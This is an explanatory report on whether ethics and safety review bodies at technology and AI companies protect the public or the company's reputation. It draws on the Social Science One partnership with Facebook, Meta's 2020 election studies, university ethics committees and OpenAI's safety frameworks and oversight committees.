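# Ethics and safety review boards inside AI developers: do they protect the public or the company's reputation?

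## What researchers found about ethics review in academic data partnerships

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often appoint people to review the company's own research projects, models or finished products for ethical problems and safety risks. An "internal review body" is any board, committee or dedicated office that does this work. People disagree about what these bodies achieve. They may protect the public, if a reviewer who sees a danger can get the company to act on it. They may also work as a reputational shield, meaning that their main effect is to protect the company from blame or distrust, whatever the reviewers intend.

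There is a similar dispute about university research ethics committees, which are older than the review boards inside AI developers. The January 2023 study *Academic Institutions in Multilateral Data Governance* looked at partnerships in which companies and governments share data with academics. The researchers concluded that some of these partnerships use academic ethics review to "mitigate reputational damage and societal distrust".

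### Ethics committees, shared data and the Facebook scandal

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. A researcher who wants to run a survey, test a drug or analyse personal records sends the committee a plan. The committee considers the risks to the people in the study, whether they have agreed to take part, and how the researcher will protect their data. It can ask for changes or refuse approval.

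This routine is harder to apply to social media data. Johns Hopkins Medicine advises researchers, in *Research Using Social Media Data with No Participant Interaction*, to generally treat such data as private unless they could not reasonably trace it back to individuals. Maria Lahman, who co-chairs the ethics board at the University of Northern Colorado, told Social Science Space (2018) that nobody had ever supervised research on the scale of Facebook's user base. She doubted that the usual process could handle consent from five million users in one dataset.

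Academics want company data because companies now hold much of the best evidence about how people behave. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily (2019) explained that companies would not give any one researcher both full access to their data and the freedom to publish without approval. Consultants got full access but needed approval to publish, so outside academics who kept their freedom to publish went without it.

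A data partnership is an arrangement in which a company or government shares data with outside researchers under agreed rules. Some companies enter one hoping to improve their products, and others openly say that it helps their image. In Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research*, a set of case studies from a US privacy think tank, representatives of the location-data company Gravy Analytics said that working with universities helped to legitimise socially beneficial uses of location data and brought good publicity. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the company from selling sensitive location data, after alleging that it had sold lists of people who had visited healthcare facilities and places of worship (FTC, 2025). University ethics boards had reviewed academic projects that used Gravy's data, but they had no role in its sales to other customers.

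Facebook's need for outside trust was more urgent. In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm hired by Donald Trump's presidential campaign, had improperly obtained Facebook data from an academic (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook $5-billion settlement in Cambridge Analytica privacy case is approved by FTC*, 2019). The academic, University of Cambridge psychologist Aleksandr Kogan, had run a personality quiz on Facebook through a private company. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, bringing the total to some 87 million users (*Scientist in Facebook data scandal says being scapegoated*, 2018). Facebook lost more than $100 billion in market value. In July 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about their control over their own information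 (FTC, 2019).

In 2015 Kogan asked for permission to use the private company's data in academic research, and the University of Cambridge (2018) says its research ethics committee rejected the application. In correspondence quoted in Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament*, the committee objected that Facebook's approach to consent "falls far below the ethical expectations of the university". The committee could refuse academic use of the data, but Kogan had set up the company a year earlier and ran it outside the university.

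Within weeks of the scandal, Facebook announced that it would open some of its data to academics who studied elections and democracy. In *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media’s Impact*, its vice president of communications and public policy and its director of research promised "independent, credible research" and accepted that an academic's misuse of Facebook data had shown the danger of sharing it (Schrage and Ginsberg, 2018). They wrote that every proposal would first need approval from a university ethics committee.

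### The study and its four cases

The 2023 study examined four data partnerships, including this Facebook project, which became known as Social Science One. The researchers chose partnerships that had published documents about their approach to ethics. They wanted to know how the partners negotiate value, risk and ethics, and whether universities end up with a particular role in the process.

| Partnership | What it is | Who controls the data | Who works on ethics |
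|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | A route for academics to study Facebook data | Facebook | University ethics committees and academic peer reviewers |
| My Health Record | Australia's national system of electronic health records | Government agencies | Medical ethics committees for clinical use; a governance board and university ethics committees for research |
| BigData@Heart | A European heart-research consortium of 19 partners, including drug companies, with data on 25 million people | The organisations that hold the records | A working group led jointly by Utrecht academics and the drug company Bayer |
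| Insight Centre for Data Analytics | An Irish research centre with four lead universities and 80 industry partners | Universities or companies, depending on the project | University ethics committees, plus a draft charter of data rights |

On a small exploratory grant, the researchers read public documents, websites, research publications and media coverage, then drew a diagram of each partnership to show who funded it, who held the data and who could get access. They report no interviews, and they did not measure outcomes such as the number of proposals that committees refused or any change in public trust. The study is therefore a better guide to how the partnerships assigned responsibilities on paper than to how people carried them out. All four partnerships are in rich countries, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The researchers accessed many of the web pages they cite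 in February 2020, almost three years before the study appeared.

### How Social Science One worked

King and Persily founded Social Science One as a non-profit intermediary between Facebook and academics. To address the standoff over access, they split the academics into two groups. A core of senior scholars signed confidentiality agreements and could see whatever company information they needed, but gave up the right to publish from it without approval. Other academics applied for particular datasets and kept their freedom to publish. The senior scholars could then vouch for data whose origins the applicants could not check.

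Facebook had a say at the start. It chose the first co-chairs together with the charitable foundations that funded the project, and it had to agree to the general topic of research. The co-chairs then appointed the other members of a commission, with advice from Facebook and the foundations but no veto for either. An applicant went through these steps:

1. The applicant's own university ethics committee approved the project. Applicants whose institutions had no suitable committee went to an outside one, and Social Science One subsidised the cost for those from developing countries.
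2. Academic peer reviewers judged the scientific merit of the proposal, its likely benefit to society, the risks to research subjects and the applicant's ethical track record. The Social Science Research Council, a non-profit body that supports research, helped to run this stage.
3. Specialists in data ethics read the proposals that passed peer review. They gave advice, and had no power to fail a proposal.
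4. The commission made the final choice. It had the last word partly because its core members knew which topics would collide with a lawsuit or a trade secret.
5. The applicant's university signed a contract with Facebook, and the applicant then asked Facebook for specific data.

The money came from outside the company. King and Persily name eight foundations, ranging politically from the Charles Koch Foundation to the Omidyar Network. (The 2023 study and Facebook's launch announcement list seven, leaving out the Children's Investment Fund Foundation.) The foundations pooled their grants so that no single one could steer a project, and they paid the senior scholars on the commission. In April 2019, some 60 researchers at 30 institutions won the first awards, according to *Facebook joins research on social media impact on elections* (2019).

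The sources conflict on who held the data. According to the 2023 study, the released data sat in Dataverse, an open repository at Harvard. Facebook had announced that the datasets would stay only on its own servers, under continuous audit. The account from King and Persily, the founders, is closer to Facebook's. In their account, Dataverse would hold the code, method descriptions and data labels, and researchers would mostly analyse the data itself on secure servers. For the most sensitive datasets, researchers might have to work inside a company facility. The founders' account is more reliable because they designed the system, and it implies that Facebook kept more control over the data than the study suggests.

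Facebook's power to refuse is also less clear than its partners made it sound. Social Science One's *Our Facebook Partnership* says the company could not reject proposals or publications unless they broke the law or endangered users' privacy. King and Persily's article lists more exceptions, including threats to the company's "proprietary information or competitive standing". Facebook's *Research Data Agreement* goes further. It required a researcher with a grant to submit a request for each dataset, which Facebook could approve or deny. If the researcher revised a rejected request, Facebook could accept or deny the new version "in its sole discretion". Facebook could therefore deny data to a project that an ethics committee, the peer reviewers and the commission had all approved.

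Researchers had more freedom to publish. They had to show Facebook their drafts at least 30 days before publication, but only so that the company could check for confidential or personal information. Facebook had no right to approve the findings. In *Research Data Agreement*, King and Persily pointed out to prospective applicants that companies rarely make this concession, and promised that the commission would report publicly if Facebook abused the privacy review.

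King and Persily required each researcher's university to be a party to the contract, which made the university responsible for any misuse by people it allowed to access the data. Facebook could audit the university's compliance and cut off access without notice. These terms were a deliberate response to the Kogan affair, in which the company had dealt with one academic acting through a private business.

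### The "trust cushion"

In the 2023 study, the researchers called this division of labour combinatorial data governance. Existing institutions, such as university ethics committees, handle ethics oversight, while the company keeps control of the data. The partners combine existing parts and build little that is new. A university or public body can then act as what the researchers call a "trust cushion" for the commercial partners, because the public already associates universities with ethics and openness, and some of that trust carries over to the project. If something goes wrong, several institutions share the responsibility.

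The researchers object that an ethics committee judges one proposal at a time under existing rules, and that nobody in the arrangement is responsible for asking whether the company should have collected the data or who should profit from it. In their account, Facebook separated creating value from judging ethics and handed the judging to others, who got modest grants and highly restricted access in return.

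Their other category is experimental data governance, in which the partners try to rethink the rules of data ethics. The Insight Centre in Ireland ran workshops and an online forum to develop a "Magna Carta for Data", a draft bill of rights for the people whose data companies and researchers use. BigData@Heart made governance a research topic in its own right and explored forms of consent that continue for as long as someone uses the data. The researchers find this approach more promising but warn against overstating it, since it has had little practical application. Its motives are also partly commercial. They describe the Insight charter as treating ethics as both a lock, which protects people, and a key, because the trust it wins makes more data available.

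A partnership can mix combinatorial and experimental governance, and the researchers place the two approaches on a continuum. All four cases use existing institutions to some degree. Social Science One is the clearest example of combinatorial governance. My Health Record also leans that way, with government agencies in charge of access, although Australian policymakers were debating new rights for people to control their own data. The Insight Centre and BigData@Heart are closer to the experimental end.

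In the abstract, the researchers state outright that academic ethics structures under combinatorial governance serve to limit reputational damage, but in the body of the paper they present the trust cushion as one possibility among others. They also note that the Insight charter makes explicit some claims they had to infer in the other three cases. They inferred Facebook's motives from the project's timing and the way it assigned responsibilities. This inference is reasonable, but it does not establish that the arrangement worked as a cushion.

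### Five features to look for elsewhere

The study does not discuss boards inside AI developers, where there may be no university and no shared dataset. It also offers no checklist. The following five features are a reading of its account of Social Science One, put in terms general enough to apply to other kinds of review:

1. The company recruits an institution with its own standing.
2. The arrangement separates ethical judgement from the making of profit.
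3. The company keeps control of the asset, which in a data partnership is the data.
4. The arrangement spreads accountability to others.
5. The arrangement limits damage to the company's reputation.

Social Science One recruited institutions that had reputations of their own. Harvard housed it, the Social Science Research Council helped run its reviews, and universities on several continents provided their ethics committees. King and Persily wrote that the process would work only if academics and the general public trusted the commission, so they filled it with well-known senior scholars. A company that gains trust this way is borrowing credibility, which is not improper in itself, since the scholars were real experts with real access.

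Ethical judgement was almost completely separate from profit. King and Persily saw this as independence, because reviewers whom Facebook did not pay could judge proposals on their merits. In the 2023 study, it meant that the business escaped review. Both descriptions are accurate. University ethics committees examined the academics' plans but had no say over Facebook's advertising or data collection. Schrage and Ginsberg also specified that the research would be "entirely forward looking", with a focus on upcoming elections, which on its face excluded Facebook's conduct in 2016. The one exception to the separation was that Facebook's own privacy and research teams also reviewed any proposal that asked for its data.

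The evidence is firmest for Facebook's control of the data, because the contract spells it out. Facebook decided on each request for data, set the manner and length of access, and could revoke it. Under Meta's *Policy guide* (Facebook's parent company took the name Meta in 2021), even a scientific journal that wanted to verify a finding had to apply for access like any other outsider. Tight control also has an honest justification, since no responsible company could have handed out copies after 87 million people had lost control of their data. Levi and Rajala (2020), replying to King and Persily in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, judged the model reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals, though perhaps not for every type of data.

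Accountability spread to others, but less completely than the 2023 study suggests. The researchers wrote that the project "distributed and outsourced" liability for research use. Meta's staff later partly supported that view, telling the Future of Privacy Forum that universities are long-lived legal entities "that can take on liability" and that their review boards serve as additional safeguards. Facebook passed on the risk of misconduct by academics, but in the contract it also promised to defend universities and researchers against claims arising from its own negligence or its own unlawful release of personal data.

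The evidence is weakest on whether the partnership helped Facebook's reputation. Facebook had an obvious motive to seek that benefit, and King and Persily listed the company's reputation among the things that a data breach would damage. But nobody in these sources measured whether the public or regulators thought better of Facebook because Harvard was involved, and the $5 billion penalty came fifteen months after the launch. The partnership also put Facebook's image at risk, because Social Science One undertook to announce publicly, without the company's permission, if Facebook broke its commitments. An arrangement meant only to protect Facebook's reputation would not have included that clause, although the clause's effect depends on whether the academics would use it.

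Several of the five features are thus compatible with honest oversight. A company that wanted strict and independent review would also recruit a respected institution and keep the reviewers away from the sales department. Control is the feature that best distinguishes honest oversight from protecting a company's reputation. The drug company Johnson & Johnson shares data from its clinical trials through the Yale University Open Data Access Project, which reviews requests from outside researchers. The company pays for the service and benefits from Yale's good name, much as Facebook benefited from Harvard's. But according to representatives of the company and the project, Johnson & Johnson cannot block a researcher's request for any reason, and neither it nor Yale knows the researcher's identity during the review. The company also has no vote on publication. It does decide which trials to offer,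 so it has some control, though less than Facebook had.

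## How well those ethics committees restrained companies

The 2023 study's description can be tested against Facebook's dealings with academics, because several of them went wrong in public and an outside observer followed one of them for three years.

### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users without in-person contact. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, and two Cornell University researchers published the method and results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each such post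 had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

The researchers counted the emotional words in what these users then wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person, so the average harm was probably slight. The public objection was mainly about consent. The researchers argued that users had given it by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts.

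Cornell's ethics committee never reviewed Facebook's mood manipulation experiment. The university said that Jeffrey Hancock, its professor on the project, had seen only results and no user data, and so had not directly done research on people. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed, in VentureBeat's *Cornell University: We didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment*, that federal policy did not require a review. But the law professor James Grimmelmann pointed out in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) that the published paper credits all three authors, including Hancock, with having "designed research".

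Grimmelmann also collected emails from Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal PNAS. Fiske wrote that the authors had told her Cornell's committee had approved the study, and that she did not think the journal should second-guess it. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, gave a different account in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). He wrote that the authors had told PNAS the project fell outside Cornell's review programme. He found it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. PNAS expects its authors to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with people, but Facebook, as a private company, was not required to follow it when collecting the data. The journal did not retract the paper.

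Cornell's name therefore gave the experiment some academic standing, even though Cornell had not reviewed it. Under the arrangement in the 2023 study, by contrast, a committee at least examines the academics' plans. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, found that journals still routinely waive ethics approval for company research, including experiments on emotions and voting. Independent academics do need approval, so they cannot repeat those experiments to check the results.

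### Social Science One after the launch

Social Science One required approval from a university ethics committee for every project, but it had trouble getting the data. King and Persily, its founders, had expected Facebook to deliver it within about two months. In August 2019, a year after the first call for proposals, the foundations paying for the research complained that 83 approved scholars had received only part of the data they had been promised. Some could not complete their projects. The foundations recommended winding the programme down if the full data did not arrive by 30 September, according to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019). Nelson's council, which helped run the peer review, paused all reviews and promised to pay existing grants in full. Social Science One and Facebook replied that they would carry on, and said the foundations'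 support had always been planned to last one year.

Facebook missed the deadline. In Social Science One's *Public Statement European Advisory Committee*, issued in December, the project's European advisers complained of "eternal delays". They wrote that Facebook had supplied a cut-down dataset with very little scientific value, and that funders had begun to withdraw. They also noted that Facebook already approved businesses for access to its data feeds, and asked for the same access for scientists. King and Persily signed the statement. The academics whom Facebook had recruited were thus willing to criticise it publicly, which is evidence against the idea that they served only to shield its reputation. The statement still gave Facebook "a great deal of credit" for being the first to try such a partnership.

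The full dataset arrived in February 2020, after twenty months. It described 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with totals for the kinds of users who had viewed or shared each one. Facebook had added random noise to the figures, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could identify individuals. The noise also ruled out some research on small groups. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily blamed much of the delay on Facebook's "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law". They thought the company was misreading European data protection law and its settlement with the FTC, but they conceded that it was Facebook that had paid the $5 billion penalty and would answer for any mistake.

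King and Persily also reported that Facebook had kept its promises not to interfere in the choice of researchers or ask to approve their findings. But for most of two years these protections made little difference, because without data, scholars with approved projects were in much the same position as if Facebook had vetoed them.

A worse problem came to light in September 2021, when The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been using it for two years when Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, one of the advisers who had signed the 2019 complaint, discovered the error. That complaint had asked for independent auditors to verify the data platforms provided, since every finding depended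 on trusting that the data were complete.

The mistake made Facebook look worse than it was, so it does not seem to have been an attempt to flatter the company. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran an earlier analysis on the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*, their estimate of the share of clicks in the dataset that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. Neither an ethics committee nor a peer reviewer could have caught the mistake by reading a proposal.

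Social Science One kept inviting proposals for the dataset until April 2023. Later that year Meta introduced the Meta Content Library, a collection of public posts from Facebook and Instagram. In August 2024 it shut down CrowdTangle, an older tool for tracking public posts that journalists had also relied on. Meta's *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023) directed academics and non-profit researchers to apply through ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan. ICPSR reviews every application, which Meta says supports "a fair and independent application process". The library includes view counts, which ICPSR says researchers had often requested. But as with Social Science One, a university body decides who may use the data, while Meta decides what data to provide.

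### Meta's 2020 election studies

In spring 2020, Meta began a more ambitious project to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. King and Persily recommended two academics to lead it, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*. Stroud and Tucker picked 15 more academics.

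Academics working with Meta's own researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Some users deactivated their accounts, others saw posts in chronological order, and others saw no reshared posts. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The academics announced in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) that the platforms' algorithms strongly influenced what people saw, but that changing them did not sway political attitudes.

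This time ethics committees had clear jurisdiction. The academics got approval from their own universities and from a private review firm. The project's official observer was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. In an article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and ethical, but concluded that the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta and that the project should not be a model for others. He explains why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix 2023).

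| Part of the project | What Meta controlled | What the academics controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Paid for the study | Refused any payment from Meta |
| Data | Held the raw data on users | Checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen |
| Design | Ruled out experiments that would need new platform features | Designed the studies within that limit |
| Papers | Could object on privacy or legal grounds | Interpreted the results and decided how to present them |
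| Order of work | Proposed finishing the on-platform experiments first | Agreed to that order |

Meta's researchers suggested completing the papers on the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects. This order affected the early coverage, much of which reported that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner did not call this manipulation, since experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

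Wagner was similarly careful about data access. One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. This may have been a misunderstanding, but it matched what former employees had told Wagner, that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. Academics who cannot see the raw data may not know which questions to ask.

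Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a more serious problem. During the study period, Meta had 63 temporary measures in place that reduced harmful content. Nobody disclosed them when the research came out, so the journals' reviewers could not consider whether users in the experiments had seen less harmful content than usual. Ethics approval was little help because ethics committees review how researchers treat participants.

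Meta and several participants describe the project more favourably. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and did not answer to it. The Annenberg School, where some of the researchers had taught or studied, stressed that they had secured the right to publish whatever they found. Wagner's evidence supports much of this. The academics had the final say when the two sides disagreed about methods, and he thought they could not have done the research without Meta. But the school's phrase "no-strings-attached access" overstates their access, because they never held the raw data. In *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), even participants who defended the project's value told Times Higher Education that future collaborations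 should not copy its terms.

The academics could not control how Meta presented their findings. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said that the papers added to evidence that its platforms' key features "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Stroud and Tucker had persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers were out, but they could not stop the company from publishing it. This is the best evidence in the record that a company sought to use academic work for its reputation, and that work had passed ethics review without difficulty.

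### Cambridge's refusal

In 2015, the ethics committee of the University of Cambridge's psychology department refused to let an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, use company data in his university research. His personality quiz had gathered the data from Facebook, and it was at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Kogan appealed, but the University Ethics Committee upheld the decision, as one of its members recounted in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Don't blame Cambridge for Facebook's privacy crisis*. The people who took the quiz had agreed to share their data, but most of the data came from their Facebook friends, who had not. The University of Cambridge says Kogan was applying again when Facebook asked for the data to be deleted, and that this ended the matter.

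The committees were right to worry about consent, and the problem was bigger than they knew. The FTC later alleged that the app had misled even the people who took the quiz into agreeing, by telling them it would not collect anything that identified them. Facebook had been on good terms with Kogan, and two of its employees co-wrote a study he published in 2015. The university pointed this out after Mark Zuckerberg suggested to the US Senate that something might be wrong at Cambridge.

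The committees were not always strict about Facebook data. Kogan said a Cambridge committee had approved an earlier project in which he collected the private messages of 1,000 to 2,000 users, all of whom had consented (Varsity's *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to 'very sensitive, private' Facebook messages*). He did not say whether the people who had written to those users had also consented. The 2015 refusal also did not protect the people whose data Kogan's company already held.

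### Whose reputation a committee protects

Cambridge could cite the refusal in its defence three years later, when Facebook tried to shift the blame. Nothing in the committees' stated reasons suggests that they had this in mind. But the sociologist Adam Hedgecoe has found other ethics committees that appear to put their university's image first. His *Reputational Risk, Academic Freedom and Research Ethics Review* (2015) reconstructs two British cases from internal emails and other documents, some obtained through freedom of information requests.

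At Kingston University in 2004, an undergraduate proposed to study why some female students turn to sex work. Ethics committee members discussed the safety of the student and the people she would interview, and cleared the project. When her supervisor asked for a fuller review, the committee added a new condition that no Kingston students could take part. The student surveyed general student opinion instead. Even that survey worried the university's press office, because the story had reached newspapers in India, an important market for recruiting students. The documents don't give the committee's reason for the condition, so Hedgecoe is inferring when he says it was meant to shield the university from embarrassment. His claim about its effect is better supported, since the condition gave participants no obvious extra protection.

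The motive is explicit in his second case. In 2008 police arrested a student and an administrator at the University of Nottingham over a copy of an al-Qaeda training manual, which the student had downloaded from a US government website for his dissertation, and released both without charge. A lecturer, Rod Thornton, protested at how the university had treated them, and his head of school then asked members of the ethics committee to review Thornton's reading lists. Reading lists involve no research participants, and one member objected that the task fell outside the committee's remit. The head of school later said he had wanted to "protect [the] School against any adverse criticism" and had used the committee because it was convenient.

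Hedgecoe chose these two cases because the documents were available, so they cannot show how common this is. He argues that the cases are probably not isolated, partly because some members of American committees openly describe protecting the institution as part of their job. One long-serving chair at the University of Chicago wrote that boards can prevent image problems by "weeding out *politically sensitive studies*". Hedgecoe proposes keeping university managers off the committees and publishing the minutes.

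His findings complicate the 2023 study's picture of universities as a cushion for companies. A committee that guards its university's name may quickly refuse a company whose data could cause a scandal, but it also has reasons to accommodate the company if the university wants its money. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, argues that technology companies can discourage criticism because they influence grants, jobs and access to the data that academics need for publications. Kirkham argues from incentives and offers no measurements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that academics under-report these ties. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its funding or fellowships, yet a search of a large publications database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's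 money. The gap is suggestive at best, because the first figure counts people and the second counts papers.

### Jurisdiction and control of the data

Cambridge's committees could stop Kogan because he needed their permission to use the data in university research. Facebook did not need a committee's permission for its 2012 experiment, and Cornell's committee decided that its own professor did not need it either. In Social Science One and the 2020 election studies, the committees had authority over the academics and approved their work. Missing or faulty data and Meta's limits on experiments then held the research back, and the committees had no power to change these.

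A more recent project with the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, follows the same pattern. Meta agreed to give four research teams data about teenagers who use its platform, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the teams may not ask for the specific content the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research on such content had already found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An ethics committee can make sure that the outside teams treat their teenage subjects properly, but it cannot give them the data needed to check that finding.

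## Who reviews safety and ethics inside AI developers, and what they decide

University ethics committees could stop a project only when it needed their permission. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whose permission a project needs. Their managers usually choose the reviewers and write the rules, and they can often overrule the reviewers' decisions. Some review powers now come from agreements with regulators and from new laws in California and the European Union.

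### Four kinds of review body

A review body's power is easier to judge from who sits on it and whom they answer to than from its name, because companies use the words "board", "council" and "committee" loosely.

An outside advisory council is made up of people who work elsewhere. Google announced one for AI ethics in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after an outcry over two of its appointments. In December 2025 OpenAI said it would set up a Frontier Risk Council to connect experienced security practitioners with its own teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). A company can usually ignore such a council without breaking any rule. Meta's Oversight Board is an exception, because Meta has agreed to follow its rulings. But the board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, and has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

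An ethics office employs full-time staff who write company-wide rules and advise product teams. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is the best-known example. Full-time staff can see far more projects than an outside council that meets a few times a year, but they answer to the same chief executive as the people they review.

In a management committee, senior employees consider a particular model or release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's safety councils are examples. The members understand the technology and see the test results early, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

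A board committee outranks management, since the board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main example among AI developers. But directors are usually part-time and depend on managers to tell them what is happening.

### The rules that reviewers apply

Reviewers of the most capable models usually work from a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The frameworks differ, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, identifies several shared elements, including a plan to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company can protect against it.

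OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI adds an area only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

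Each area has two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability creates a danger with no ready precedent. One example is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

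The word "sufficiently" gives reviewers wide discretion, because OpenAI sets no figure for the risk that may remain and describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative. The company can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. A university ethics committee, by contrast, cannot lower the standard of consent just because another university has done so.

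Law has begun to give these documents some force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the first. The group points out that OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, which leaves out the promise to halt development of a Critical model. That framework also says only that OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts.

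The criticism is fair on those points, but the newer framework is broader in other ways. Its definition of severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than thousands of casualties. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, a category OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI says it uses both documents together, and the newer one refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on a release.

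### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. The group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation that the chief executive or designee can accept or reject. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

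The group's judgement depends on the staff who test the models, and reports differ on how OpenAI now organises them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. That makes the advisory group more important, because its members are supposed to consider all the risks of a release together.

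The Safety and Security Committee sits above management and has gained power since OpenAI's board created it in May 2024. At first, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the directors leading it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman later left the committee, and by February 2025 it had the authority to delay a release until it was satisfied on safety, according to OpenAI (2025).

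The committee's current powers rest on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the two officials allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The committee is part of the Foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release. The agreements also oblige the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI could rewrite the Preparedness Framework on its own, but it would find it much harder to abolish the committee, because it promised both states that it would keep it.

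Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he has the right to observe the company board's meetings. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members all sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect. They were therefore overseeing a company they also helped direct.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and has since worked on testing AI models for the US government. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour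 they can verify, and said that his joining was not an endorsement. A company looking only for a reassuring name would be unlikely to choose someone who would say this on the day of his appointment, but his expertise does not show how much influence he will have.

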